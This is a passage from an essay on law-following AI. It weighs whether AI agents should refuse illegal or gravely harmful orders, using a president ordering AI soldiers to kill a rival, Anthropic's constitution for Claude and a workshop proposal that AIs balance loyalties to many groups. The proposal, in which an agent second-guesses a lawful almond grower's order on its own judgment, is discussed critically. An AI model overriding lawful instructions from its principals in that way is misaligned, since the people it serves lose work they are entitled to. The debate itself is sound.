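Such limits matter most when the principal is a government. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan discuss a president who orders AI soldiers to kill a political rival. Law-following soldiers would refuse because the order is illegal. If the president's allies first changed the law to allow it, only an ethical limit would make them refuse. Anthropic considers this kind of problem in the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026. The company notes that laws can change in ways that make harmful concentrations of power more likely, and it wants Claude's support for checks and balances not to depend on what the law requires.

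The developer would choose these limits, which brings back the problem that law-following AI was meant to reduce. A short list of grave harms makes this easier to accept, because people with very different politics can agree that an AI shouldn't help murder a rival or hide a serious danger from a child's parent. Publishing the list would let people object to it.

According to the proceedings by O'Keefe and colleagues, some participants at the 2025 workshop on law-following AI suggested a more flexible approach, in which an AI could owe duties of loyalty to many groups, perhaps including the general public, and balance them. An agent given the almond grower's order would then have to weigh the harvest against the neighbors' health. The legislature made that choice, perhaps badly, when it passed the exemption, and the neighbors can vote against the legislators responsible. A short list of grave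 harms would leave the choice with the legislature, since the list would probably not cover exhaust from a leaf blower.
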